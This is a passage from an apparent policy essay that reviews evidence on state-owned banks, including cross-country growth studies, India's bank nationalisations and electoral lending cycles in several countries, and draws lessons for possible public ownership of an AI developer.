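These results do not support the development view either. Gerschenkron expected state banks to be most useful where private finance was least developed, but Körner and Schnabel found the most harm there. They admitted they could not easily explain why state banks would do better in developed financial systems.

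The estimate for the United States also needs caution because it describes what happened in similar countries whose governments owned banks. The US government owned none of the country's ten largest banks in 1970.

### Comparing a country with itself

All these studies compare countries, so an unmeasured difference between countries can look like an effect of bank ownership. Country fixed effects partly solve this problem by giving each country its own baseline. The estimate then shows whether a country grew faster or slower than usual when the state owned more of its banks.

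Suppose country A has corrupt courts, a banking system that is 80% state-owned and growth of 1% a year, while country B has honest courts, 20% state ownership and growth of 3%. Comparing the two suggests that state banking is harmful. Now suppose A sells some of its banks, the state's share falls to 50%, and growth stays at 1%. A regression with country fixed effects compares A with itself before and after the sale. Its courts were equally corrupt in both periods, so its unchanged growth counts as evidence that ownership made no difference.

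Fixed effects control only for country characteristics that stay constant, so they cannot separate the effect of nationalising banks from that of other harmful policies a government adopts in the same years. They also rely entirely on countries where state ownership of banks changed, and in most countries it changes little. In Körner and Schnabel's sample, the state's share in 1970 strongly predicted its share in 1995. The estimates are therefore imprecise, and a finding of "no effect" may mean only that the data cannot detect one.

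Körner and Schnabel repeated their analysis with fixed effects, using two periods, one before and one after the mid-1990s. They again found that state ownership does less harm where finance is more developed, but their finding about political institutions did not hold.

*Bank ownership around the world* (Panizza, 2024) has the largest dataset, covering more than 6,500 banks in 181 countries from 1995 to 2020. Panizza also co-wrote the 2007 reappraisal with Micco, so the 2024 paper is not a wholly independent check on it. The state's average share of bank assets over these years was about 8% in advanced economies, 19% in middle-income countries and 47% in South Asia.

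Panizza compared the state's share of banking in one year with growth over the next five, in the 127 countries with enough data. More state ownership went with faster growth, but adding fixed effects shrank the estimate by two-thirds, and what remained could be due to chance. The estimate became slightly negative among middle-income and low-income countries taken separately. His earlier paper, which looked at growth over both five and ten years, also found no reliable link.

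The main estimates fit in one table if each is converted to the change in annual growth associated with ten percentage points more state ownership.

| Study | Countries and period | Method | Change in annual growth, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Porta and colleagues | 85, 1960–95 | Starting income only | −0.23 |
| La Porta and colleagues | 52 to 82, 1960–95 | Adding government distortions | About −0.13 |
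| Andrianova and colleagues | 83, 1960–95 | Adding schooling and property rights | −0.09* |
| Andrianova and colleagues | 118, 1995–2007 | Adding quality of regulation | +0.32 |
| Körner and Schnabel | 78, 1970–2007 | Countries with very little private credit | −0.12 |
| Panizza | 127, 1995–2020 | No fixed effects | +0.28 |
| Panizza | 127, 1995–2020 | Country fixed effects | +0.09* |

*Could be due to chance.

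The standard error of Panizza's last estimate implies a 95% range from about −0.05 to +0.24 points, so a loss as large as the one La Porta and colleagues reported looks unlikely for the average country in recent decades. For low-income countries alone, the range is wider, from about −0.26 to +0.11, and a loss of that size remains possible.

The change in sign between the older and newer studies may also reflect which banks remained state-owned. Governments sold hundreds of banks in the 1980s and 1990s, and if they tended to sell the worst ones, the rest would look better. None of these studies tests that explanation.

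### Crises and state ownership

The political view also implies that state banks make a financial system less stable, because bad loans eventually cause losses. La Porta and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. Countries with more state ownership in 1970 later had higher inflation, and a 1999 survey rated their banks as less sound, but the link between state ownership and actual banking crises was weak. La Porta and colleagues also noted that the link could run in either direction, since political lending might cause a crisis, and a crisis might lead the government to take over failing banks.

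Timing can help to separate the effects of state ownership from its causes. After the global financial crisis of 2008, the state's average share of bank assets in advanced economies rose from 6% to 9% by 2014, then fell to 5% in 2020. A comparison of countries in 2014 would have shown more state ownership where banks had recently failed, although most of the failed banks were private.

Panizza (2021) looked at state ownership of banks in the year before each crisis began, the year it began and the year after, between 1995 and 2018. Countries with more state ownership were somewhat less likely to have a crisis the following year, and state ownership was higher after a crisis. The journal version, *State-owned commercial banks* (Panizza, 2023), summarises this as crises predicting state ownership and not the reverse.

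The second half of that summary has stronger support. When Panizza controlled for inflation, credit growth and falls in the currency, the increase after a crisis could have been due to chance, but the lower risk beforehand remained.

That lower risk does not prove that state banks lend more carefully. State backing discourages runs, and a government can cover a state bank's losses at taxpayers' expense before they turn into a crisis. Micco and colleagues report that Brazil's federal government absorbed the bad loans of two large state-owned banks at a net cost of about 6% of GDP. Panizza's own bank-level data show more bad loans at state-owned banks than at private ones.

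### The limits of national averages

Even a perfect estimate of state ownership's effect on growth would leave out most of what matters for judging a state-owned firm. Growth depends on many things besides banks, so careless lending that costs a country 1% of its income might not be detectable in a sample of a hundred countries. National figures also don't show who received the loans, so researchers can't use them to test the political view against the agency view.

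Average effects across poor and rich countries are weak evidence about a country with strong institutions. Opponents of the Sanders bill cannot infer from the work of La Porta and colleagues that a public stake in OpenAI would be badly run, because most of the harm they found was in countries with insecure property rights and little private finance. Supporters cannot infer much from the later positive estimates either. The evidence suggests that public ownership of an AI developer would do less damage in a country with strong courts, a free press and competent officials than in one without them. This is plausible but only moderately well supported, since the effect of political institutions disappeared when Körner and Schnabel compared each country with itself over time.

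## India's bank nationalisations as a natural experiment

In April 1980 the Indian government took over every private bank with deposits above 2 billion rupees, but not the smaller ones. Both groups had branches in the same districts and operated under the same courts, regulator and lending rules. Economists have used the cut-off to isolate the effect of state ownership more reliably than comparisons between countries can.

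### The takeovers of 1969 and 1980

Singh (2019), in *50 Years of Bank Nationalization*, counts 361 bank failures in India between independence in 1947 and 1958. Large industrial families controlled most of the private banks, which lent mainly to industry and commerce. Farming received 2.1% of bank credit in 1967. That year the government tried a policy it called social control, which set new rules on who could sit on bank boards and let the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, appoint and dismiss senior managers. Singh considers the policy largely a failure, though it had only two years to work.

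In July 1969 Indira Gandhi's government nationalised the 14 private banks with deposits above 500 million rupees. These banks ran 54% of the country's bank branches. The state already owned the State Bank of India and its affiliates, so its share of branches rose to 84%. In 1980, soon after Gandhi returned to office, her government nationalised six more banks with another 8% of branches, which left about a tenth of branches private.

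The nationalised banks remained companies and kept most of their staff. The government replaced their directors with its own appointees, who included officials and representatives of industry, farming and the public. *Banking Reform in India* (Banerjee, Cole and Duflo, 2004) reports that shareholders received roughly the face value of their shares.

In the same years the government imposed the same rules on state-owned and private banks, so these rules cannot explain a difference between the two. In 1974 the Reserve Bank told banks to lend a third of their credit to a "priority sector" of farmers, small firms and similar borrowers by 1979, and it later set a higher target of 40% by 1985. A bank that fell short had to lend the difference to the government at very low interest. From 1977 a bank also had to open four branches in places without a bank for every branch it opened in a place that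 had one.

### Comparing banks on either side of the line

In *Financial Development, Bank Ownership, and Growth. Or, Does Quantity Imply Quality?*, Cole (2008) compared the five smallest banks that the government took over in 1980 with the 18 largest that it left private. He chose 18 because their combined assets roughly matched those of the five. The government selected banks solely by their nationwide deposits, and the takeover was a surprise, so no bank could shrink to escape it. Credit and deposits had grown at similar rates in the two groups during the 1970s.

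His cleanest test uses 1,513 towns and villages whose only bank branch in 1980 belonged to one of these 23 banks. Nationalisation put the whole local banking market under state ownership in some of these places and left it private in the others. Few new branches opened afterwards, so the takeover still determined almost exactly whether a place had state or private lenders in 1992. The places were also fairly alike. Just over half of India's one-branch towns had gained their branch since 1977, mostly because of the four-for-one rule, and officials had applied the same criteria to every bank.

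Cole estimated the equation

outcome = β × N + g(S) + h(D) + district effect.

N is 1 if the town's branch belonged to a nationalised bank and 0 if it did not. S is the size of the parent bank across India, and D is the town's bank deposits in 1980. Because of the district effect, he compared towns only with others in the same district, which share soil, weather and local government. The function g is a smooth curve that accounts for any gradual increase in farm lending with bank size, so β measures only the additional difference between banks above and below the line. He also ran a version on 2,443 places, including cities, that had at least one branch of a bank near the line.

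### More farm credit, less of it repaid on time

Nationalisation changed who got credit. Among towns with a single bank branch, farming's share of lending in 1992 was 26 percentage points higher where the state had taken over the branch. The average share across all these towns was 38%. Nationalisation had no measurable effect on lending to small industry, which the government had also named as a priority. Small industry's share was one point higher, with a margin of error of about four points.

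At first, lending also grew faster in towns whose only bank branch was nationalised. During the 1980s it grew 11 percentage points a year faster there than in other one-branch towns, enough to more than double lending over nine years relative to those towns. The nationalised banks as a whole did not grow faster than the private ones in that decade, so the extra lending probably replaced lending elsewhere.

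In the 1990s, after the government had relaxed many of its controls, credit grew about four percentage points a year more slowly in towns whose only branch had been nationalised, and two points more slowly in nationalised towns in the wider sample. Both gaps could be due to chance. Cole also warned against treating them as an effect of ownership, because the two groups of towns were no longer comparable after a decade of different lending. Credit may have grown more slowly because the banks were cutting back after lending too much, or because the government had become less willing to cover their losses.

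Borrowers in nationalised towns eventually paid lower interest rates. In 1992, when the Reserve Bank still set most rates, there was no difference between nationalised towns and others. By 2000 banks could set their own, and rates on similar loans were 1.7 percentage points lower in nationalised towns, when a typical rate was about 15%.

Borrowers from nationalised banks also repaid less reliably. In one-branch towns, where on average 10% of farm credit was more than six months overdue in 1992, the share was 18 percentage points higher if the branch was nationalised. In the wider sample the gap was 7 points. For other kinds of loan it was about 4 points, which is borderline statistically significant. These results fit both the political view and the agency view, and Cole's separate work on lending before elections is better evidence for choosing between them.

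The extra farm credit had no measurable effect on farm investment. Village-level figures for farm output don't exist, so Cole looked at irrigation and tubewells (drilled wells for pumping groundwater) in about 700 villages in 1991. Farm credit in the nationalised villages had more than doubled relative to the others, yet they were no more likely to have a tubewell and had no more irrigated land. But the tubewell estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect. About 31% of the villages had a tubewell, and the margin of error includes an increase of 16 percentage points, which would raise that share by half. Cole also acknowledged that families may have spent the money on schooling or medicine.

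He found one sign of harm. In the wider sample, the share of people working in trade in 1991 was 4 percentage points lower where the state had taken over all the branches, and the share in industry was 2 points lower. These gaps are large relative to the averages of 8% and 7%. But he had no comparable figures for 1981, so the places may already have differed, and he found no reliable gap in the one-branch towns.

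### Few banks and a gap in size

The sample covers 1,513 towns, but ownership varied only between 23 banks, and the state took over just five of them. If one of the five happened to have careless managers, that would affect lending in hundreds of villages. Cole adjusted his margins of error for this, but the adjustment cannot make up for having so few nationalised banks.

The nationalised banks were also larger, with average deposits of 3.7 billion rupees against 0.73 billion at the private ones. Ideally, many banks would sit just above and just below the line. Here the curve for bank size has to cover a wide range with few banks in it, so the results can depend on how it is drawn. For example, in Cole's figures for whole banks, credit in the 1990s grew 9 points a year more slowly at the nationalised banks than at the private ones, but the gap vanished when he allowed the effect of size to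 change from one decade to the next.

Records of what banks lent for, and of late payment, begin only in the 1990s, so they cannot show whether the branches that were later nationalised already lent more to farmers before 1980. The available 1981 data are reassuring, although the margins of error are wide. Towns in the two groups had similar amounts of credit, literacy rates and shares of people working in farming.

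### How ordinary regressions mislead

Cole also ran the kind of regression a researcher would have to use without the 1980 cut-off. It relates credit growth to the state's share of branches in 1980 across nearly 12,000 places, with the same district effects. The table shows the estimated effect on annual credit growth of moving from fully private to fully state-owned branches.

| Period | Ordinary regression | One-branch towns | Wider sample near the line |
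|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | 0* | +11 | +5 |
| 1991–2000 | −3 | −4* | −2* |
| 1981–2000 | −1 | +3* | +1 |

*Could be due to chance.

For the whole period, the ordinary regression suggests that state ownership slowed credit growth, while the comparison around the line suggests that it made little difference or helped slightly. For the 1980s, the ordinary regression misses a very large increase.

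An invented district shows how this can happen. It has two quiet towns, where the State Bank has long had the only branch and credit grows 10% a year, and two busy towns with private branches, where it grows 15%. The government nationalises the branch in one of the busy towns, and credit growth there rises to 18%. The ordinary regression compares the three towns with state-owned branches, where growth averages 12.7%, with the one remaining private town, where it is 15%. This makes state ownership appear to lower credit growth by 2.3 points. Comparing only the two busy towns correctly shows that it raises growth by 3 points.

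The cross-country studies are open to the same error. The main estimate by La Porta and colleagues implies that full state ownership of banks lowers growth by slightly more than 2 percentage points a year. Cole calculated that a loss of 2 points a year would have left the nationalised villages more than 30% poorer than their neighbours after twenty years. Farm employment usually falls as incomes rise, and the changes in it were far too small for an income gap of that size.

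Comparing neighbouring villages can also miss some of the harm. When the government puts new capital into its banks, taxpayers in every village pay, so the cost does not appear in the difference between villages. His results are good evidence about local effects, but they cannot show whether nationalisation was worth its cost to the country.

### Private banks under the same lending rules

Banerjee and colleagues used the same deposit cut-off to study whole banks. For each of 42 banks, they calculated the share of credit that went to a given use, adjusting for the districts where the bank operated. They then measured the jump in that share at the cut-off.

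| Use of credit | Gap in 1992, in points | Gap in 2000, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | +8 | +3* |
| Rural areas | +7 | +2* |
| Small industry | +1* | +2* |
| Trade, transport and finance | −7* | −4* |

*Could be due to chance.

A positive figure means that nationalised banks lent a larger share. The gaps are smaller than those in the one-branch towns partly because farming took only 11% of all bank credit in India. A simple comparison of averages suggested that nationalised banks also lent 2 points more to small industry, but the difference disappeared when Banerjee and colleagues allowed for bank size. They also found no sign that nationalised banks favoured the industries named in the government's five-year plans.

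By 1992, state ownership had produced more farm and rural lending and little else. The gaps between state-owned and private banks had shrunk by 2000, either because private banks had become more energetic or because the government had loosened its control over its own banks.

The number of rural branches grew more slowly at nationalised banks than at private ones, by about 7 percentage points a year in the 1980s and 9 in the 1990s. Urjit Patel, an economist who commented on the paper, thought this might be partly because the nationalised banks already had many rural branches.

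The priority-sector rule looks less effective once the lending totals are broken down. Between 1995 and 2003, the priority sector's share of credit rose from 30% to 44% at private banks and from 37% to 43% at state-owned banks. Patel pointed out that the government had widened the definition of the priority sector over that period, and that housing loans accounted for much of the private banks' increase. Private banks still missed their separate target for farm lending year after year. They could do so because the only penalty was having to lend the shortfall to government agencies at low rates.

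A change in lending rules could also move credit within a state-owned bank. In January 1998 the government raised the maximum value of machinery a firm could own and still count as small industry, from 6.5 million rupees to 30 million. Banerjee and Duflo followed 253 borrowers at one of the better state-owned banks. Credit limits for the newly eligible firms grew by 5.4% in 1997 and 11.3% in 1998. Growth for the smaller firms, which already qualified, fell from 11.1% to 7.6%.

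The newly eligible firms' sales rose almost as fast as their loans, so they were expanding and not just replacing expensive debt with cheap debt. An extra 1,000 rupees of credit raised annual profit by about 750 rupees, and defaults did not rise noticeably. The state had owned this bank for years without getting enough credit to these firms, and changing the definition of eligibility did more to get it to them. But Banerjee and colleagues had no matching records from a private bank, so they could not tell whether private lenders neglected such firms just as badly.

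They concluded, quite tentatively, that India should privatise the nationalised banks, supervise them more strictly and keep the priority-sector rules. They wanted the government to insist that private banks lend more to farmers, and thought private owners would be less likely to divert such loans for political reasons. They also suspected that the extra farm lending might reflect political pressure to make imprudent loans.

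### Did rural branches reduce poverty?

The best-known evidence on whether the branch rules did any good comes from *Do Rural Banks Matter?*, a 2002 paper by the economists Robin Burgess and Rohini Pande that appeared in its final form in 2005. It studies the four-for-one branch rule, which applied to all commercial banks from 1977 to 1990.

Burgess and Pande used the timing of the rule to estimate how rural branches affected poverty. Simply comparing states with many and few branches would not work, because banks prefer to open where business is improving anyway. Before 1977, new rural branches increasingly went to states that already had plenty of banks. Between 1977 and 1990 they went disproportionately to states that had few, and after 1990 the pattern reversed again. If poverty in the states with few banks fell faster while they were getting more of the new branches, and nothing else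 that affected poverty followed the same pattern, the branches were probably the cause.

Burgess and Pande found that a 1% increase in the number of rural places with a bank, relative to population, reduced poverty by 0.42% and raised output by 0.34%. They found that the output gains came from outside farming.

The weak point is the assumption that nothing else changed. Buliskeria and Baxa (2020), in *Do Rural Banks Matter That Much?*, set out objections from the economists Arvind Panagariya and Anjini Kochar. Panagariya showed that the 1977 rule was the latest in a series. From 1962 banks had to open one branch in a place without a bank for every two elsewhere, and the government tightened that ratio in 1967 and again in the 1970s. Kochar pointed to the Integrated Rural Development Programme, which began in 1979 and subsidised credit for the poor. That programme, or several policies together,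 might have caused a fall in poverty after 1977.

Buliskeria and Baxa reran the analysis on the original data. They reproduced the published results, but found similar trend breaks when they assumed the rule had begun in almost any other year between 1970 and 1984. In the journal version, *Do rural banks matter that much?* (2022), the effect on poverty disappeared once they allowed for the other changes in the licensing rules. Rural poverty also fell faster in the 1990s, after the rule ended. The branches may still have helped, but this method cannot show how much.

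Even if the original result held, it would be little evidence about ownership, because the branch rule applied to private banks too. State-owned banks opened most of the new branches because they already had more than four-fifths of all branches when the rule began. Cole concluded that the government could have imposed the branch and lending rules without nationalising any bank, and that rural areas might have done as well or better.

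### What private banks did after 2005

A later rule on bank branches allows a better test, because by then India had large, growing private banks. In September 2005 the Reserve Bank began to base licences for new branches partly on how many a bank proposed to open in "under-banked" districts, those with more people per branch than the national average. Young's *Banking and growth* compares districts just above that average with districts just below it, which should be nearly identical except for the rule.

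By the start of 2012 the rule had added about ten private branches to the average under-banked district near the cutoff, about half the number such districts typically had. Private lending rose at once, and by 2006 there were about 6,200 more private loan accounts per district. The rule did not affect lending by state-owned banks. Farm credit grew in rural areas and small towns, and Young estimated that each additional 1,000 private accounts raised crop yields by 2.3%. He also estimated that each new private branch raised local income by 0.33%, using night-time light measured by satellite as a proxy for income.

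Other researchers who studied the same rule mostly agree. *Branching Out in Banking Deserts* (Kulkarni, Mahajan and Ritadhi, 2024) found that manufacturers in under-banked districts borrowed and invested more, especially small and young ones. *Bank Presence and Health* (Cramer) found less short-term illness in these districts six years later. *Banking Reform, Credit Allocation, and Local Real Effects* (Bharat, Gozen and colleagues, 2025) also found that private banks expanded and state-owned banks did not, but in its data the new lending did not raise firms' sales.

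The rule probably worked because private banks wanted licences for branches in richer places, which the Reserve Bank controlled. Without such a condition, private banks are choosier. Chakraborty and Mitra (2024), in *Bank Entry, New Loans, and Misallocation*, found that when India let in new private and foreign banks, lending rose by 5% to 10% for big firms and not at all for others.

### Rules or ownership?

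Singh credits nationalisation with the spread of banking. Between 1969 and 1990, the share of branches in rural areas rose from 18% to 58%, and farming's share of credit rose from about 2% to 16%. These increases are large, but the government changed both ownership and banking rules in those years, so the totals cannot show which mattered more. Private banks' branch numbers grew faster than those of state-owned banks between 1969 and 1980.

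His more recent evidence is harder to dismiss. In 2014 the government launched a national scheme to give every household a bank account. State-owned banks and regional rural banks opened more than 96% of the accounts, and private banks opened the rest. State-owned banks are bigger, which explains part of the gap. But private banks had also done little after 2005, when the Reserve Bank advised all banks to offer basic accounts with no minimum balance. State-owned banks opened nearly 90% of those accounts. In the same period, private banks quickly opened branches in under-banked districts, where doing so helped them get licences for branches elsewhere.

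The evidence therefore favours rules for goals that a regulator can count and is willing to back with a serious reward or penalty. Public ownership achieved more where the penalty was weak, as with farm lending, or where the government relied on advice. The results were poor in farming, at least, where the extra loans defaulted more often and produced no measurable investment. India has also never tried strict rules without a large state-owned banking sector alongside them. Private banks had only about a tenth of branches in the 1980s, and a wholly private industry might have resisted the four-for-one rule more successfully.

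The lesson for AI is to check whether rules binding every developer would achieve a goal before crediting public ownership. If a state-owned developer tested its models more thoroughly than OpenAI did, the fair comparison would be with an OpenAI that faced the same testing law and a real penalty for breaking it. India's experience suggests that the remaining gap would be small for duties a regulator can count, such as running required tests before each release.

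## Loan records, elections and political favour

Either vote-seeking politicians or careless managers could explain why India's extra farm loans were repaid so badly. The dates of the loans help show which, because only politicians have a reason to want the money to arrive shortly before an election.

### Farm credit and state elections in India

In a 2009 paper, *Fixing Market Failures or Fixing Elections?*, Cole compared bank lending in India's districts with the calendar of state elections. Each state normally elects its assembly every five years, but the states vote in different years. A national event such as a rise in interest rates therefore affects both states that are voting and states that are two or three years from a vote.

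Two invented states show how the comparison works. In 1994 only state A votes, and farm credit grows by 15% in A and 9% in B. In 1996 only state B votes, and farm credit grows by 8% in A and 14% in B. Credit grows 6 percentage points faster in the voting state both times. A lasting difference between the states would have favoured the same state in both years, so the election probably caused the gap.

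State governments can also call elections early, and they may pick a year when farming is doing well and credit is growing anyway. Cole therefore used the year each election was due under the five-year rule, which a government cannot change.

Farm credit from state-owned banks grew 5 to 10 percentage points faster in election years. The largest increases came in districts where the parties were closely matched, and those districts got no special treatment in other years. A vote-seeking politician would want the money to go to closely matched districts, because a loan in a safe district wins few seats.

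Private banks showed neither pattern, although they lent to farmers in the same states and under the same priority-sector rules. This weakens the most obvious non-political explanation, that farmers want to borrow more around elections, because higher demand should have raised private lending too.

Repayment suffered, and farm output did not measurably rise in the years of extra credit. Output depends so heavily on rain that a small gain could have gone unnoticed. But farmers need seed and fertiliser every year, so a lender trying to help them would have little reason to lend more in one year out of five.

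Nitish Kumar, in *Political Interference and Crowding Out in Bank Lending* (2020), found that when elections pushed up farm lending in India, manufacturers got less credit. A factory owner who is refused a loan in such a year cannot tell that the election was the reason, so those who lose out are unlikely to complain about the favour.

### Elections in other countries

India could be unusual. Dinc (2005), in *Politicians and banks*, looked for the same pattern in 36 countries between 1994 and 2000. He took the ten largest banks in each country and counted a bank as state-owned if the government controlled at least 20% of it. He measured whether the gap in loan growth between state-owned and private banks changed in years when the country chose its head of government. The main analysis excluded India because the state owned all ten of its largest banks, leaving no private banks for comparison.

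In the 19 emerging economies, the gap moved in favour of state-owned banks by 5.5% of a bank's assets in election years. Dinc estimated that this equalled about 11% of the average state-owned bank's loans, or 0.5% of the median country's GDP per state-owned bank per election. He found no similar change in the year before or after an election.

More than half of that gap came from private banks, whose lending in election years was lower by 3.1% of their assets. Lending by state-owned banks rose by only about 2.4% of assets compared with ordinary years. Private bankers may lend less when they cannot tell who will govern next, so some of the state-owned banks' apparent generosity could be that they did not cut back too. But private lending did not rebound after the vote, as it should have if bankers had merely been waiting. The result is also somewhat fragile. It held after controlling for growth,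 inflation, exchange rates and government deficits, but it could have been due to chance when Dinc compared equal numbers of state-owned and private banks in each country.

Dinc found no election effect in the 17 developed economies. But the margin of error runs from about −5% to +4% of assets, so the result doesn't rule out an effect most of the size of the one in emerging markets. Dinc also pointed out that regional and local governments own many of the state-owned banks in rich countries. Their politicians care about local elections, and he had tested only national ones.

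By law, local politicians help run Germany's savings banks, and county elections fall in different years in different states. Germany also has cooperative banks, which do similar business but have no politicians in charge. Englmaier and Stowasser (2014), in *Electoral cycles in savings bank lending*, compared the two kinds of bank over the election cycle and found that savings banks systematically adjusted their lending to the local electoral calendar. The extra loans reduced the savings banks' profits, and defaults rose roughly three years after each election, too late for voters to take them into account.

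The sums in Germany are modest. According to *Electoral Credit Supply Cycles Among German Savings Banks* (2015), the average savings bank lent firms an extra €7.6 million in a local election year, or €3.4 billion across all savings banks. Credit growth rose by 0.7 percentage points, about 40% above its normal rate. The Indian increase in farm credit was around ten times as large.

Germany has an electoral lending cycle despite its independent courts, free press and competent bank supervisors. Strong institutions seem to make the favours smaller without ending them. A cycle this small is also consistent with the cross-country studies that found no harm from state banking in rich democracies.

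*Electoral Cycles in Bank Lending Explained* covers 294 German savings banks in eight states from 2006 to 2016. The banks most likely to adjust their lending before county elections had a politician as chairman, many politicians on the supervisory board, or a board that one party dominated.

### Loans to politicians' firms in Pakistan

Electoral cycles show when politicians interfere, but not who benefits. Khwaja and Mian (2005), in *Do Lenders Favor Politically Connected Firms?*, could identify the beneficiaries because they had the central bank's record of every corporate loan in Pakistan between 1996 and 2002. The record covered more than 90,000 firms and listed the directors of each. They counted a firm as politically connected if any of its directors had stood for a national or provincial assembly in 1993 or 1997. Most of the firms had only a few owners, so the candidate was usually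 an owner as well as a director.

Connected firms made up 23% of borrowers and received 37% of the lending. They borrowed 45% more than comparable firms and defaulted about 50% more often. The whole difference in defaults came from government banks, where connected firms' default rate was 11 percentage points higher than other firms'. At private banks, connected firms defaulted slightly less often than other firms.

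A politician's firm might be more ambitious and want more credit from every lender. Khwaja and Mian controlled for this by looking only at firms that borrowed from both government and private banks and comparing each firm's loans from the two, since its demand for credit should affect both. Government banks lent connected firms 29% more than this comparison would predict. The gap was largest, at 56%, for connected firms that went on to default.

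Political power mattered as well as political connections. When a firm's politician won office, its borrowing from government banks rose by 20% relative to its borrowing from private banks, which fell. A firm's government loans were about 10% smaller where voter turnout in its politician's constituency was 10 percentage points higher. Khwaja and Mian treated the turnout result as only suggestive, because constituencies with high turnout may differ in other ways.

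Politicians obtained these favours through their power over bank employees' careers. The government appointed the chairman, president and board of each state-owned bank, and the board controlled hiring, dismissals and the terms offered to defaulters. A loan officer who refused a politician could expect a transfer to a worse post. Private banks worked under the same regulations and could look up the same credit histories, but ministers did not control their officers' jobs.

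Khwaja and Mian estimated the cost at between 0.3% and 1.9% of GDP a year. They called these figures speculative, and they reached the higher one by assuming that the money lost in defaults produced no net return.

### Cheaper loans in Italy

Pakistan in the 1990s had weak institutions, and no elected government had finished its term in the previous decade and a half. Italy was a rich democracy, although it had serious problems with patronage. Sapienza examined loan contracts that 85 Italian banks made between 1991 and 1995, when state-owned banks held more than half of the country's bank assets.

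In almost nine cases out of ten, the firm had loans from both a state-owned bank and a private one in the same year, so Sapienza could compare the rates it paid on each. All the banks could look up the same risk score for a firm before lending to it, so a difference in rates probably reflected different aims rather than better information.

State-owned banks charged 0.44 percentage points less than private banks, after adjusting for differences between the banks such as size. On a loan of €1 million, that saves the borrower €4,400 a year. The firms were not short of credit, since on average they had used less than 14% of what private banks were willing to lend them. The largest firms got a discount of about 0.55 points and the smallest about 0.41, the reverse of what a bank would do to help borrowers whom the market neglected.

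Sapienza then linked the discounts to party politics. Until 1993, a committee chose the banks' top managers, and parties had seats on it in proportion to their strength in parliament. It filled 131 posts in three meetings at the end of 1992. She used newspaper reports to identify the chairman's party at 36 banks, and compared the rates each bank charged in a province with the votes that party had won there.

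Borrowers paid lower interest rates where the bank chairman's party was stronger. A large national bank with a Christian Democrat chairman charged 0.125 percentage points less in Avellino, where his party won 52% of the vote, than in Bolzano, where it won 7%. Weak incentives might lead managers to price loans badly, but they don't explain why rates would be lower where the chairman's party won more votes.

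However, the gap between Avellino and Bolzano is less than a third of the average discount, even though it is close to the widest in the country. Party strength therefore explains some of the cheap lending, but most of it may have other causes. Sapienza had no data on how individual borrowers voted, so she could not show that the money went to the party's supporters and not just to places where the party was strong.

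### What Brazilian firms gave in return

As Lazzarini, Musacchio and colleagues pointed out, these studies don't show what firms did with the money. Carvalho (2013), in *The Real Effects of Government-Owned Banks*, examined how manufacturers used loans from Brazil's national development bank, BNDES, which helped to finance about 30% of the country's manufacturing investment in the years he covered. Brazil's president appoints the bank's chief executive and board and can dismiss them at will.

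Carvalho used employment records for the plants of more than 13,000 manufacturers between 1995 and 2005. He looked at states whose governor was an ally of the president, had won the last election narrowly and now faced re-election. In those states, large firms in the industries that BNDES favoured hired more workers just before the vote, and borrowed more from BNDES for projects in the same place at the same time. Firms that were too small for its direct loans, or in industries it did not favour, showed no such increase. Neither did firms in states where an allied governor had won easily.

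The new jobs lasted, but firms with plants in several states offset them by growing more slowly elsewhere after the election. Politically useful states gained at the expense of others, and the country as a whole gained little. Carvalho estimated that the jobs moved in this way equalled 18% to 36% of all the jobs created by the firms in his sample. He concluded that politicians were paying for the jobs with cheap credit, and he found evidence that this helped them at the polls.

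The governors seem to have recognised that politics influenced BNDES lending. Geraldo Alckmin, an opposition governor of São Paulo, complained in the press that BNDES kept refusing projects in his state while quickly approving those in states that the president's party governed.

Carvalho suggested that politicians may prefer loans to tax breaks or grants because the cost of loans is harder for voters to see. Evidence from Turkey offers some support for this. *Elections and economic cycles* (Economic Research Forum, 2020) reported that local government budgets there had shown no electoral cycle since the ruling AKP came to power in the early 2000s. State-owned banks' lending to companies did follow an electoral cycle, which differed between provinces according to their politics.

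### When redirected credit is legitimate

An elected government is supposed to redirect resources. Voters may want more credit for farmers or more jobs in poor regions, and a public bank is one way to provide them. A critic who calls every departure from private lending "capture" is assuming that private lending was right.

Good evidence supports this reply. Barboza, Pessoa and colleagues (2020), in *What Have We Learned About the Brazilian Development Bank?*, reviewed 70 studies of BNDES, the bank Carvalho studied. They concluded that its loans generally raised investment, employment and exports, above all at small and medium-sized firms. Two of the four reviewers worked for BNDES, so some caution is warranted. Joaquim, Netto and Ornelas (2025) studied a sudden expansion of lending by Brazil's government-owned commercial banks, which was meant to weaken a few dominant private lenders. Private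 banks cut their rates, especially for smaller firms, and employment grew at a low cost per job, but defaults on government bank loans also rose.

Some of the findings about favouritism could equally reflect legitimate social aims. Italian state-owned banks gave firms a discount of 0.75 points in the south, compared with 0.44 in the north. Unemployment was four times as high in the south, but patronage was also more common there, so either could explain the larger discount. High default rates are also ambiguous. In Pakistan, government banks with an explicit social purpose, such as lending to small firms or farmers, had a default rate of about 42% but did not favour politicians' firms.

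The favouritism in Pakistan had two features that a social purpose cannot explain. It came entirely from the government banks that were supposed to run on commercial lines, and it was just as strong when the firm was in a different province from its politician's constituency, where he had no voters to help.

The timing of the loans is also hard to explain as development policy. A government that wanted to support Indian farming or Brazilian industry would have no reason to lend more in the year of a close election, or to favour states where an ally might lose. The extra loans in India did not measurably raise farm output and were repaid at a lower rate than usual. This is evidence against the argument that politicians who need votes make sluggish banks lend what they should have been lending all along.

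Private ownership does not eliminate the problem. A World Bank article on Mexico reported that private banks there lent to politically connected firms in exchange for favours, and that the practice was worth about 1.6% of the banks' net income. The loss from the extra defaults was about 0.004% of GDP a year. Khwaja and Mian's estimate of the same kind of loss in Pakistan was 0.15% to 0.30%, at least 35 times as much. The two countries differ in many ways, but a private bank pays for its own bad loans and so has a reason to limit such lending.

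### What a politician could redirect at an AI developer

If a publicly owned AI developer follows the same pattern as state-owned banks, the politicians who appoint its leaders would redirect its resources to help their supporters, most of all before close elections and in ways that outsiders find hard to detect. The favours would probably be smaller in a country with strong institutions, as they were at public banks in Germany.

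| What politicians could redirect | What a favour might look like | Nearest case in banking |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Cheap or early computing time for a supporter's company | Larger loans to politicians' firms in Pakistan |
| Access to models | The most capable models for friendly firms or agencies first | Lower rates in Italian provinces loyal to the chairman's party |
| Contracts and building sites | A data centre in a state where an allied governor faces a close race | Factory jobs in Brazil |
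| Release dates | A popular product launched before an election, with less testing | Farm loans in Indian election years |
| Model behaviour | Answers that flatter the government, or looser limits on its own use | None |

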